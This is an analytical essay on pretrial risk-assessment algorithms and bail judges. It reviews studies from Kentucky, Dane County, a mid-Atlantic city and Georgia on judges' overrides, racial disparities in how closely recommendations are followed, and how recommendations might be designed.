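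The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm leaves out. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better judges for people with the same score.

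The better judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim, so some of their advantage may come from reducing risk rather than predicting it. If treatment prevents misconduct, the judge will appear to have predicted well in the comparison with the algorithm. The distinction might not matter to a court, but an algorithm that only decides between release and detention can't order treatment.

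The weaker judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime during pretrial release, their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the largest drop, about 12 points, in the second shift. The better judges showed no detectable change.

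The tool had recommended releasing most of the additional people in jail. Angelova and colleagues think a vivid case makes every defendant seem more dangerous for a while. Fear of blame would produce the same pattern, and researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from court records.

The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when setting money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, addiction and what the person could afford, and less on demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, but the answers fit what the judges did in court.

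### Stricter overrides in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia seem to make much better overrides than these judges. A tool there scores people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommends a level of supervision, which the officer can raise or lower. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) compared 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cutoff between levels. The overall rearrest rate within three years was 61%. Rearrest rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower when officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended. Choosing lighter supervision made no significant difference.

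This is weak evidence that the officers judged risk well. Stricter supervision may reduce crime no matter who receives it, in which case increasing it at random would have worked too. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers were stricter with riskier people, so the true benefit should be larger. But the people given stricter supervision were slightly older than those whose officers followed the tool, and had fewer prior felony arrests. Both differences would predict fewer rearrests even without stricter supervision.

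### The trial in Dane County

Judges in the mid-Atlantic study always saw the tool, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County that allows this comparison, because the judge saw the tool in only about half the cases. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and record.

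The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family or record. The judge chose mainly between cash bail and release on a signature, a lenient form of bail.

The published comparisons cover 1,891 people from the first year, about 40% of the cases in the trial. At first sight, the printout did nothing. Lenient bail went to 705 of the 943 people without a printout and 705 of the 948 people with one. But those equal totals hide changes in both directions, which appear in the case counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

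| | Without printout | With printout | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail where the tool recommends it | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.4 |
| Cash bail where the tool recommends it | 43.3% | 51.6% | 8.3 |
| Adherence across all cases | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 |

The 5.6-point rise in adherence has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The printout made decisions more lenient for some people and harsher for others, and the two effects cancelled out. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate of lenient bail would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

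This is also some of the best evidence from a criminal court that harsh advice can make decisions harsher, which couldn't be tested using Kentucky's law. Decisions appear to shift more in response to harsh advice than to lenient advice, as we would expect if decision-makers fear blame, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Imai and colleagues also tested their assumption that the tool's use in one case didn't affect decisions in others, and found support for it. Learning over many months would be harder to detect.

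### Judge alone, judge with tool, tool alone

Agreeing with the tool more often is an improvement only if judges make better decisions as a result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* counts two kinds of error: granting lenient bail to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither if given lenient bail.

The second kind of error, needless cash bail, can't be observed directly, but random assignment makes it possible to measure how the printout changes its rate. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave on lenient bail. If the judge grants lenient bail to more of these people with the printout than without it, needless cash bail must fall by the same amount.

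In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, the share of all defendants who got lenient bail and committed no new crime was 52.4% without a printout and 53.1% with one, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share who got lenient bail and did commit a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two types of error together fell by 1.7 points. By the same calculation, errors for missed court dates rose by 0.8 points. Chance could explain either change, and the later paper finds no significant effect on any type of error.

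Seeing the recommendation didn't noticeably improve the judge's overrides either. For instance, when the tool recommended cash bail, seeing that recommendation didn't make the judge any better at identifying people who could safely be given lenient bail.

Judges made the final decision in every case in the trial, but the tool's recommendation is also known for each one. When the tool recommended cash bail and the judge granted lenient bail, the researchers can observe the outcome. When the judge set cash bail against the tool's recommendation, they can't observe what would have happened under lenient bail, so they calculate the best and worst possible results instead of assuming an answer.

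The tool would have set cash bail for 36% of people, compared with about 25% for the judge. It would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge, without clearly preventing more misconduct. For new violent crimes, the tool would have made significantly more errors in total.

For the other outcomes, whether the judge or the tool does better depends on how bad each error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crimes, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below those values, the data don't show which is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

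They also looked for the cases in which showing the judge the tool would help most. The best rule they found, showing it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, would reduce errors by only about 1 point. Llama 3, a language model far less capable than current ones, did no better than the tool when they gave it the same facts about each person. Like the tool, it recommended needless cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it.

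### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues remove its effect by matching the algorithm's release rate to the judge's. The Dane County comparison uses the tool's actual recommendations, which depend on the cut-off local officials chose. A tool can rank people very well and still produce bad recommendations if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

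Suppose 30 of 100 defendants would miss court if given lenient bail. A tool ranks all 100 perfectly by risk, but officials have set it to recommend cash bail for the riskiest 45. The judge sets cash bail for 25 defendants, 20 of whom would have missed court.

| | Needless cash bail | Missed court dates after lenient bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, cash bail for 45 people | 15 | 0 | 15 |
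| Judge, cash bail for 25 people | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Tool, cash bail for 25 people | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The perfect tool makes as many errors as the judge when it uses the officials' cut-off. Anyone who thinks needless cash bail is worse than a missed court date should prefer the judge. If the tool recommends cash bail for only 25 people, as the judge does, it clearly outperforms the judge. The method from the mid-Atlantic study would correctly score this tool far above the judge, and a comparison like the one in Dane County would also be correct in not doing so.

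How the two errors are weighted matters for the same reason. When the judge's decisions and the algorithm's recommendations would release the same number of people, whichever leads to fewer cases of misconduct must also jail fewer people needlessly, so there is no need to decide which error is worse. In Dane County the tool's recommendations are harsher than the judge's decisions, so comparing them does require deciding that.

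The studies also differ in how they account for defendants who were kept in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate how these defendants would have behaved if released by extrapolating a linear trend, which gives precise estimates that are wrong if the trend isn't linear. The Dane County researchers assume much less, so their results are less likely to be wrong but are often inconclusive. They also don't need to know who paid bail, because they compare bail decisions rather than releases from jail.

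Some of the disagreement could reflect real differences between the two places. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from its own cases and updated it several times, while Dane County used a national one. The judge in Dane County also had a police account of every incident and sometimes heard from both lawyers, so there were more chances to learn something useful that the tool had missed. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, some judges beat the algorithm, so a court with few judges could do well because it happens to have good ones.

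The Dane County study included cases in which judges did not see the tool, and it found no clear benefit from seeing it. Angelova and colleagues had no such cases and could not test this, so the two studies do not conflict on whether seeing the tool helps judges.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The simplest next step would be to run another test on existing data. The Dane County researchers' method works for any rule that a computer can apply to the case records, so they could move the tool's cut-off until it recommended cash bail for 25% of people, as the judge did, and compare the two again. If the tool then did better than the judge, its cut-off was the problem. If it still did worse, the judge probably knew something that the tool didn't. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full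 trial for the county. The full trial has about two and a half times as many cases as the interim data, so using it would narrow the range of possible answers.

A new trial could replace guesswork about people in jail with observed outcomes. Courts can already see what happens when a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, but not what would happen if they released the people whom the judge wants to jail against its advice. A court could release a random sample of this second group, provided the judge agrees and the law allows either decision. The judge's overrides would be improving on the tool's ranking if the people in this sample got into trouble more often than those the same judge released against advice, and making it worse if they got into trouble less often.

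## Whether the same recommendation is followed equally for different defendants

Suppose 100 white defendants and 100 Black defendants all have Ray's score of 13, and the law recommends lenient bail for all of them. Judges follow the recommendation for 70 of the white defendants and 60 of the Black defendants. The other 30 white defendants and 40 Black defendants face money bail, so Black defendants are a third more likely to face it despite having the same score and recommendation.

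Disparate adherence means that judges follow the same recommendation at different rates for different groups of defendants with the same score. It is one way that selective adherence, such as when judges follow detention recommendations more closely before an election, can become unfair to a particular group.

A racial gap in bail decisions can come from the scores themselves as well as from judges following recommendations unequally. In Kentucky, Black defendants had an average score of 6.4 and white defendants 5.3, mainly because more of the Black defendants had missed court dates, felony convictions or violent convictions on their records. Albright's slides show that if judges had granted lenient bail exactly when the law recommended it, white defendants would have received it 94.8% of the time and Black defendants 91.5%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points that comes entirely from the scores.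 The actual figures after the law were 46% and 36.7%, a gap of 9.3 points.

Judges granted lenient bail less often to people with several points on the risk score than to people with none, so Black defendants would have done somewhat worse even if every judge had treated people with the same score alike. Albright treats the extra six percentage points as a hint of disparate adherence, but to find it we have to compare people with the same score.

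### The gap that opened in Kentucky

Before the 2011 law introduced the recommendation, judges granted lenient bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Afterwards, among the low- and moderate-risk defendants the recommendation covered, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail. Among high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

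In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright ran the difference-in-differences analysis separately by race. The law raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. When all defendants were analyzed together, the estimated gap between these increases was 8.0 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the true gap could be quite small or nearly twice as large.

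The result also holds at individual scores. Before the law, the two groups' rates of lenient bail often overlapped, and at a few scores Black defendants were more likely to get it. After the law, white defendants were consistently more likely to get lenient bail at the scores the recommendation covered. These comparisons are rough because the data include only about 22,700 cases with Black defendants and only twelve weeks from before the law. If cases arrived at an even pace, about 2,300 of the cases with Black defendants came from before the law, spread across 25 possible scores.

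Albright reported in a 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. Megan Stevenson, using data from the same state, found that the same law had no remaining effect on racial disparities in release once she allowed for differences between local courts. These findings are compatible because Albright studied how often judges overrode the recommendation, while Stevenson studied the law's effect on disparities in release.

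### Judges who treat everyone alike

The numbers at the start of this section, 70 and 60, could come from judges who each follow the recommendation more often for white defendants. They could also come from two judges who pay no attention to race at all:

| | White defendants | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge, follows 75% of recommendations | 80 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
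| City judge, follows 50% of recommendations | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **100** | **60** |

Within each courtroom, the judge follows recommendations at the same rate for Black defendants as for other defendants. The gap appears only in the statewide rates, because a larger share of Black defendants come before the judge who follows fewer recommendations.

In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Stevenson found that judges in the whiter, more rural places became more lenient after the law. When she allowed each circuit court to change in its own way over time, the law no longer appeared to affect the racial gap.

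Albright's main estimate controls for how lenient each judge usually is, but not for how much each judge changed when the law took effect. When Albright lets that change vary by judge, the 8.0-point difference shrinks by 75%, to about 2 points, and is no longer statistically significant. Letting it vary by county gives a similar result.

| | Outcome | What the analysis allows for | Change in the racial gap after the law |
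|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson, 2018 | Release from jail | Each circuit court changing in its own way | None detected |
| Albright, 2024, main estimate | Lenient bail | Score, charge, record, county, and each judge's usual leniency | 8.0 points wider |
| Albright, 2024, second estimate | Lenient bail | All of that, plus each judge's own response to the law | About 2 points wider, not significant |

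Albright's and Stevenson's findings can therefore both be right, and Albright describes them as consistent. Across the state, the same recommendation helped Black defendants about half as much as it helped white defendants with the same score. Most of this gap arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Neither researcher finds clear evidence that individual judges followed it less often for their Black defendants than for their white defendants.

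It also matters whether a study measures lenient bail or release. Kentucky had only 4 extra releases for every 16 to 22 extra grants of lenient bail. If that ratio were the same for both races, an 8-point gap in lenient bail would become a gap of 1.5 to 2 points in release, which a researcher could easily miss. But the ratio may well differ, because a group with less money would gain more freedom from each grant of lenient bail and lose more when a judge refused it.

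The 2-point gap that remains within judges' own caseloads doesn't prove that those judges were even-handed. If that estimate is about as noisy as the original 8.0, individual judges could have treated Black defendants several points worse, or somewhat better.

The racial comparison has the same problem as the main study. The law required judges to consider the risk label and also added the recommendation, so the figures of 17.5 and 9.4 points reflect both changes. If judges in the cities were already asking for the label before 2011, the law changed less for them, and part of the 8.0-point difference would come from the label requirement. Albright corrected the headline estimate for this, but not the race estimates.

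The April 2025 version of Albright's paper doesn't mention race in its abstract, introduction or outline of sections. The paper is about another subject, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that Albright has withdrawn the result. But these figures come from the 2024 version, written before the headline estimate fell from 50% to 30–40%.

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a *Kentucky Law Journal* article that cites both researchers, calls the state's disparities "the result of risk assessment tools". It suggests more research, teaching judges about the tools, and perhaps revitalizing the algorithm. A better algorithm would do little about this gap, which appeared between people with identical scores. Training each judge to treat Black and white defendants alike might not do much either, if most of them already do. To close the gap, a state would have to get the judges who follow the recommendation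 less often to follow it more often for all defendants.

### Why some judges responded less

Albright examined which judges changed least, using the 114 who had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law and who handled 97.5% of the cases. On average, a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation 4.1 points less. At that rate, a judge in a county where 30% of defendants are Black would respond about 10 points less than one in a county where 5% are, a large difference given that the average response was about 15 points.

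Albright suggests that the recommendation gives a judge less political cover in a racially mixed county. She cites Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller, who found that punishment in Southern courts is harshest where about 40% of defendants are Black. The most mixed counties in Kentucky are near that level.

Other differences between counties could explain the relationship. Judges in bigger counties may have more experience and be more set in their ways, or may have seen more of the people they released get into trouble. Albright collected data on judges' race, sex, experience and elections, on misconduct among their past defendants, and on local crime. Accounting for these factors did not shrink the relationship much. But once the analysis includes whether the county is rural, the link with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant. Few counties have many Black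 defendants, so it's hard to separate the effect of a county's racial mix from the effect of its being urban.

According to Albright, Diag Davenport's *Discriminatory Discretion* (2023) offers a related theory of how an algorithm can influence decisions by affecting decision-makers' "image concerns", or worries about how a decision makes them look. If judges expect more criticism for releasing people from one group than from another, the same recommendation may not protect them equally in both cases.

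The Kentucky data offer a partial check on this kind of theory. If judges' worries depend on the defendant's race, there should be a gap within each judge's own caseload, where Albright finds only about 2 points. Most of the Kentucky gap is between judges, as we would expect if their worries depend on the local electorate. But rural judges' habits would also produce a gap between judges, so this is far from confirming that image is what matters.

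### Rich and poor defendants

Unlike court records, an experiment can show how the same judge would have treated the same person with a different background. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran one with 340 judges for *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). Each judge read one written case about a person convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. Half the versions described a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and half a computer technician with a degree. The versions also differed in whether they included a risk assessment, but were otherwise identical.

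Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the estimated chance that a judge would choose jail or prison:

| | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 |

Judges were about 14 points more lenient towards the poorer defendant without the risk assessment, but about 17 points harsher towards him with it. The average across the two defendants hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.8%, because the two effects cancelled out, as they did in Dane County.

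Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by the two purposes of sentencing, punishing past crime and preventing future crime. Poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a crime but more likely to commit another. A judge who is thinking about blame may therefore go easier on the labourer, but a risk assessment focuses the judge on the risk of future crime, and then his poverty counts against him.

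In the experiment, the technician did better and the labourer did worse when judges learned that both had the same risk. This is hard to explain if a tool only supplies information. If judges started out thinking the labourer was riskier, learning this should have brought their estimates closer together and been worse news for the technician than for the labourer. The result fits better with Green and Chen's finding that seeing a score makes people give risk more weight, provided judges also find the same score more worrying when the person is poor.

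If the four versions went to equal groups, about 85 judges read each one, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The reversal, a swing of about 30 points, is harder to dismiss as chance. But it probably needs repeating more than an expected result would, because Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected the defendant's class to matter by itself, without changing how judges responded to the risk assessment.

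Skeem and colleagues also chose a case that left judges as much discretion as possible, with a defendant of moderate to high risk who could plausibly get either probation or jail. They accept that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where a judge has a fuller file and meets the people involved. The experiment also can't show whether adding "we recommend probation" to the risk information would have helped the labourer.

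### Equal adherence, unequal overrides

*Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, found a kind of disparity that an adherence rate doesn't measure. They recruited 554 people online in June 2018 and showed each of them profiles of 25 real defendants from a pool of 500. Participants estimated each defendant's chance of pretrial misconduct, as in Green and Chen's later test of pre-filled answers. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score, which Green and Chen had built without using race. The profiles stated the defendant's race, which a judge would also know.

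Participants who saw the score matched it exactly in 40.8% of their answers about Black defendants and 40.8% of their answers about white defendants. The differences were in the other answers:

| Compared with the score, participants' estimate was | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

People raised their estimates above the score more often when the defendant was Black, and lowered them more often when the defendant was white. An auditor who compared only how often estimates matched the score would miss this difference, because the match rates were equal for both groups.

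Green and Chen also measured how strongly the score pulled people's answers. For each defendant, they took the average answer of people who had not seen the score (c), the average of those who had (t), and the score itself (r). The score's influence is then:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

The influence of a risk score is 0 if people ignore the score and 1 if they adopt it. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. So if people's own estimate was 30% and the score was 40%, their final estimate would be about 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

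Green and Chen report this as a 25.9% stronger influence, which is correct but makes the difference sound larger than it is. On average, a score higher than people's own estimate raised their answer by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this difference falls just short of statistical significance. Nearly all the difference in influence came from defendants whose score was about 10 points higher than people's own estimates.

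It is less clear how much of this was a reaction to race itself. The score pulled people's estimates up more for Black defendants even after Green and Chen controlled for record and charge. But people went above the score more often for defendants who were young, were charged with violence, or had more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and race made no significant difference once the analysis included those facts. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this tendency still affected them more.

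The score already included most of those facts. Someone who sees a score of 40%, notices three old convictions and moves up to 50% is counting the convictions twice. This can hurt the group with the longer records even if nobody intends any unfairness. A judge who knows the label, hears about an old felony over the phone and decides that "moderate" must be too low could just as easily make the same mistake.

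The effect may not be the same size in judges as in lay people, and evidence from other studies is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2024 systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity but also found that good studies are scarce. But Riley (2024) cites research suggesting that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants and count against Black and Latino ones. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia departed from the tool in ways that favoured young people and disfavoured Black defendants. The average disparity across many courts could easily be near zero even if some of those courts have serious disparities.

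### How a court could check

A court could start checking for unequal adherence by counting how often judges follow the recommendation for each group at each exact score. Risk labels are too coarse for this, since Kentucky's "moderate" label covers every score from 6 to 13. If one group sits mostly at the top of that range, a judge who reacts to the underlying record will seem to treat the groups unequally. The audit should also count harsh and lenient overrides separately, because *Disparate Interactions* shows that adherence can be equal across groups even when the overrides differ in direction.

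An audit of this kind needs many cases. With 100 people in each group, as in the example of 70 and 60, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in seven. With 400 in each group, it would produce one about three times in a thousand. Few judges see 400 defendants of each race at a single score, so in practice an audit has to combine cases across scores, adjusting statistically for the score, or combine cases from several judges.

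Pooling judges, as in Kentucky, mixes differences between judges with differences in how each judge treats defendants. The audit should therefore report both the gap across the whole court system and the average gap within each judge's own cases. Defendants experience the system-wide gap, which matters even if no single judge is unfair. The within-judge gap is needed to decide how to address it. Reporting only the within-judge gap would have made Kentucky's disparity nearly disappear, while reporting only the system-wide gap would have suggested that hundreds of judges were discriminating in their own courtrooms.

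Judges probably also differ outside Kentucky. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), by researchers at Duke University, found that small formulas can capture most of what the magistrate judges it studied decide. But in some cases those judges differ substantially, so similar defendants are treated unequally. An auditor could fit a formula to each judge's past decisions, apply all the formulas to the same list of defendants, and see which group would lose most from being assigned an unfavorable judge.

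Interpreting a gap in adherence also requires knowing what judges would have decided without the recommendation. Suppose lenient bail is recommended for 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and judges grant it to 70 of the white defendants and 60 of the Black defendants. If judges would have granted it to 60 and 50 without the recommendation, the recommendation helped 10 people in each group and the 10-point gap already existed. If they would have granted it to 50 in each group, the recommendation helped 20 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, which created the gap. Researchers can distinguish these cases only with records from before the recommendation was introduced or a trial that withholds it at random.

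Facts missing from the score are harder to deal with. Suppose judges follow the recommendation in 80% of cases without a weapon and 40% of cases with one, whatever the defendant's race. If 25 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black defendants have cases involving a weapon, adherence is again 70% for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. Comparing only cases with a weapon, or only cases without one, would remove the gap.

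If adjusting for whether police found a weapon removes the gap between groups in how often judges follow the same recommendation, the gap may be justified. But a weapon may be a poor predictor of who will miss court, and police may search one group more than the other. Adjusting for past convictions is even more doubtful, because the score already includes them. If judges count a defendant's record a second time, controlling for the record will account for the gap without making it any fairer. It makes sense to publish the gap with and without each adjustment, and to check whether each fact adjusted for predicts misconduct among people with the same score.

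The score may also be biased, in which case people with the same score don't have the same risk. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, so its residents collect more arrests for the same behaviour. At a given score, perhaps 15% of them would miss court, compared with 20% of everyone else. Judges who followed the recommendation equally for both groups would then impose money bail on the lower-risk group at the same rate, and this would look fair in an audit of adherence. If the score instead understates one group's risk, judges who follow the recommendation less often for that group may be correcting a mistake.

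Comparing how released people with the same score behave can help, but it leaves out everyone the judges detained. Comparing strict and lenient judges can only partly fill that gap. If the outcome is rearrest, heavier policing inflates both scores and rearrest rates, which makes the scores look accurate. Missed court dates are a better test because they depend less on where the police patrol.

Some recommendations are also overridden before the judge sees them. Riley points out that pretrial officers have discretion too, which they exercise out of public view. If an officer raises a recommendation from release to supervision and the judge agrees, the court's records will show that the judge followed the recommendation. An audit should therefore start from the recommendation that the rule produces for the raw score and track every later change.

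## Whether judges should see a recommendation, and who should set it

An audit can show that judges follow a recommendation unevenly, but not whether they should have received one. Some people want judges to see an explicit recommendation, and others only a probability or a label. Another proposal is to give judges advice only in certain cases. Critics of risk tools would stop using the tools altogether.

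### Recommending what the legislature wants

The case for a recommendation is mostly democratic. It is a question of values how much jail time is justified to prevent a missed court date, and if nobody answers it for the whole state, each judge answers it alone. Suppose one judge sets money bail for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct, and a colleague does so only above 30%. Someone at 20% then goes home or faces money bail depending on which judge is on duty. Voters can't do much about this, because a judge doesn't announce a limit and may not know what it is, whereas a legislature has to write its answer down and vote on it.

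The usual reply is that judges may know something the tool doesn't, and will sometimes ignore it if they feel pressure to follow the recommendation. This matters less if judges' overrides are poor, and in the mid-Atlantic city most judges' overrides made things worse overall. A more practical problem is that the legislature may not get what it voted for. Kentucky's judges rejected the recommendation more often than they followed it, and followed it less often in counties with more Black defendants.

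### Giving judges only the forecast

People who want judges to see only a probability can agree that the decision involves values and still think the judge should weigh them, because no legislature can list every relevant fact in advance. For example, a defendant with a 20% chance of missing court might have a newborn at home, or might have threatened a witness.

But if the tool gives only a probability, the two judges with limits of 10% and 30% can still decide the same case differently. With a label, someone has to decide where "moderate" ends, and a judge may take the word as advice. Even a bare number can change how people weigh risk, as it did in Green and Chen's bail experiment. A tool that withholds the recommendation is therefore probably less influential, but still not neutral.

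### Hiding the recommendation in the forecast

A designer who disagrees with judges about how bad each kind of mistake is may be tempted to adjust the forecast itself. *Algorithmic Social Engineering* (Cowgill and Stevenson, 2020) is named for the practice of using algorithms to nudge decision-makers towards particular social outcomes. The paper analyses this practice with models of strategic communication, in which an adviser who wants something different from the listener chooses what to reveal.

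Suppose a judge sets money bail for anyone with more than a 25% chance of misconduct, and the designer thinks the limit should be 40%. Of 100 defendants, 30 have a 10% chance and 70 have a 35% chance. If the tool reports these figures accurately, the judge grants lenient bail to 30 people. The designer wants lenient bail for all 100, so he makes the tool report 20% for everyone.

At first this works. Then the judge notices that people with a score of "20%" get into trouble more often than that. Their true average is 27.5%, which is above the judge's limit. If the judge has no other information, all 100 defendants now face money bail, including the 30 who would have avoided it with accurate scores.

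Real judges have other information, so they would more likely rely on their own impressions. Either way, the tool is no longer useful. Cowgill and Stevenson conclude that predictions lose their information when designers use them to express policy preferences, and that decision-makers may then ignore them. They want designers to keep preferences and predictions separate.

A judge might not notice for a long time, since judges rarely get statistics on the people they released. But a defence lawyer or a journalist with the data could work it out, and judges would then have good reason to distrust even the honest scores.

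None of this is an argument against Kentucky's law. The legislature put its preference in a statute and didn't change the twelve questions, so a judge could reject the recommendation and still trust the risk label. ICE came closer to social engineering when it changed its flight-risk scores along with its recommendations. Cowgill and Stevenson also argue that skewed predictions are of limited use when the problem is what decision-makers want rather than what they know. If Albright is right that judges fear blame for lenient mistakes, an open recommendation is a better remedy than a skewed score, because it reduces the blame a judge would face for such a mistake.

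### Recommending only some of the time

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider an algorithm that can recommend either of two options or make no recommendation. In a bail case, it could recommend lenient bail, recommend money bail, or leave the judge to decide unaided.

They assume that advice never pushes anyone away from the option it recommends. In any given case, the judge will then either follow whatever the tool recommends or ignore it:

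- If the tool makes a recommendation and the judge would follow it, the decision is the recommendation.
- Otherwise, the decision is whatever the judge would have chosen without one.

A recommendation changes a decision only when the judge follows it and would otherwise have chosen differently. It helps only if that other choice would have been worse. So its designer needs to learn where judges make mistakes, which is a different task from predicting who will miss court.

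Suppose an invented judge decides 100 cases, and we somehow know the right decision in each.

| Kind of case | Cases | Judge right without advice | Tool right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record, minor charge | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Long record, routine charge | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Charge where the police account matters most | 30 | 25 | 18 |
| **Total** | **100** | **81** | **80** |

If the tool gives advice in every case and the judge always follows it, she gets 80 cases right, one fewer than she would without it. If it gives no advice in the last group, she gets 87 right (38 + 24 + 25), more than she or the tool would get right alone.

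McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea with a simulated hiring task. Each participant made 25 decisions with recommendations from a randomly assigned algorithm. The researchers had designed the most successful algorithm on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, when they are unsure. Participants with its help did better than participants with no advice, and better than the best algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen's finding that people rely more on advice when they don't get it every time.

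The idea is harder to apply in court. In the hiring task, the researchers knew every applicant's true ability. A court can't easily list its judges' mistakes, because it never learns which detentions were unnecessary.

Judges may also read something into a missing recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this, and suggest that decisions without advice might improve because people can put more effort into those cases. Virginia's sentencing tool is a less hopeful example, since judges there became harsher towards people whose forms had no recommendation ticked. A court that wants "no recommendation" to mean "use your own judgment" would have to say so on the form, and judges might not believe it.

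### Using no tool

People who would drop the tools can point to disappointing results in many fields. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

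People who use an algorithm may do worse than the algorithm alone but still better than people without it, so a finding that they do worse than the algorithm is weaker evidence against using tools in court than it seems. Few people would let an algorithm jail defendants by itself, so the relevant comparison is between judges with the tool and judges without it. The Dane County trial made that comparison and found no clear benefit, which is a better argument against using the tool.

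But judges without a tool still apply their own limits, which nobody can inspect. Most of the mid-Atlantic city's judges did worse than the algorithm while looking at its scores, and it is hard to see why the city's judges would do better without the scores.

There may be a stronger case for keeping the recommendation and dropping the score. Kentucky's score excluded only about a tenth of defendants from the recommendation of lenient bail. A law that recommended lenient bail for everyone, perhaps with exceptions for certain charges, would have given judges almost the same protection from blame. It would also have kept any bias in the records used to calculate the score from affecting the recommendation. The obvious objection is political, because legislators would have had to recommend lenient bail for the riskiest defendants too.

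### How official guidance moved away from detention

In the first places to adopt the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the scores came with a "decision making framework", a grid that matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* explains that Arnold Ventures, which now manages the tool, replaced this grid with the release conditions matrix in 2018. The judge now decides first whether to release the person, and consults the matrix only about the conditions.

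Besides removing recommendations of detention and money bail, APPR wants courts that still use older versions to stop automatically raising the release level for serious charges or other fixed criteria, as New Orleans does for anyone with a violence flag. It also advises against orange or red boxes, because most people in them succeed on release and the colour may alarm the judge. This advice could be seen as nudging judges towards leniency or as removing a nudge towards jail.

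APPR excludes detention mainly because a court can order it before trial only if no conditions of release would give reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime. APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* describes the federal detention process that the US Supreme Court approved in *United States v. Salerno*. That process has safeguards that a grid can't provide: the defendant has a lawyer and can present evidence, the government must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, and the judge must make written findings.

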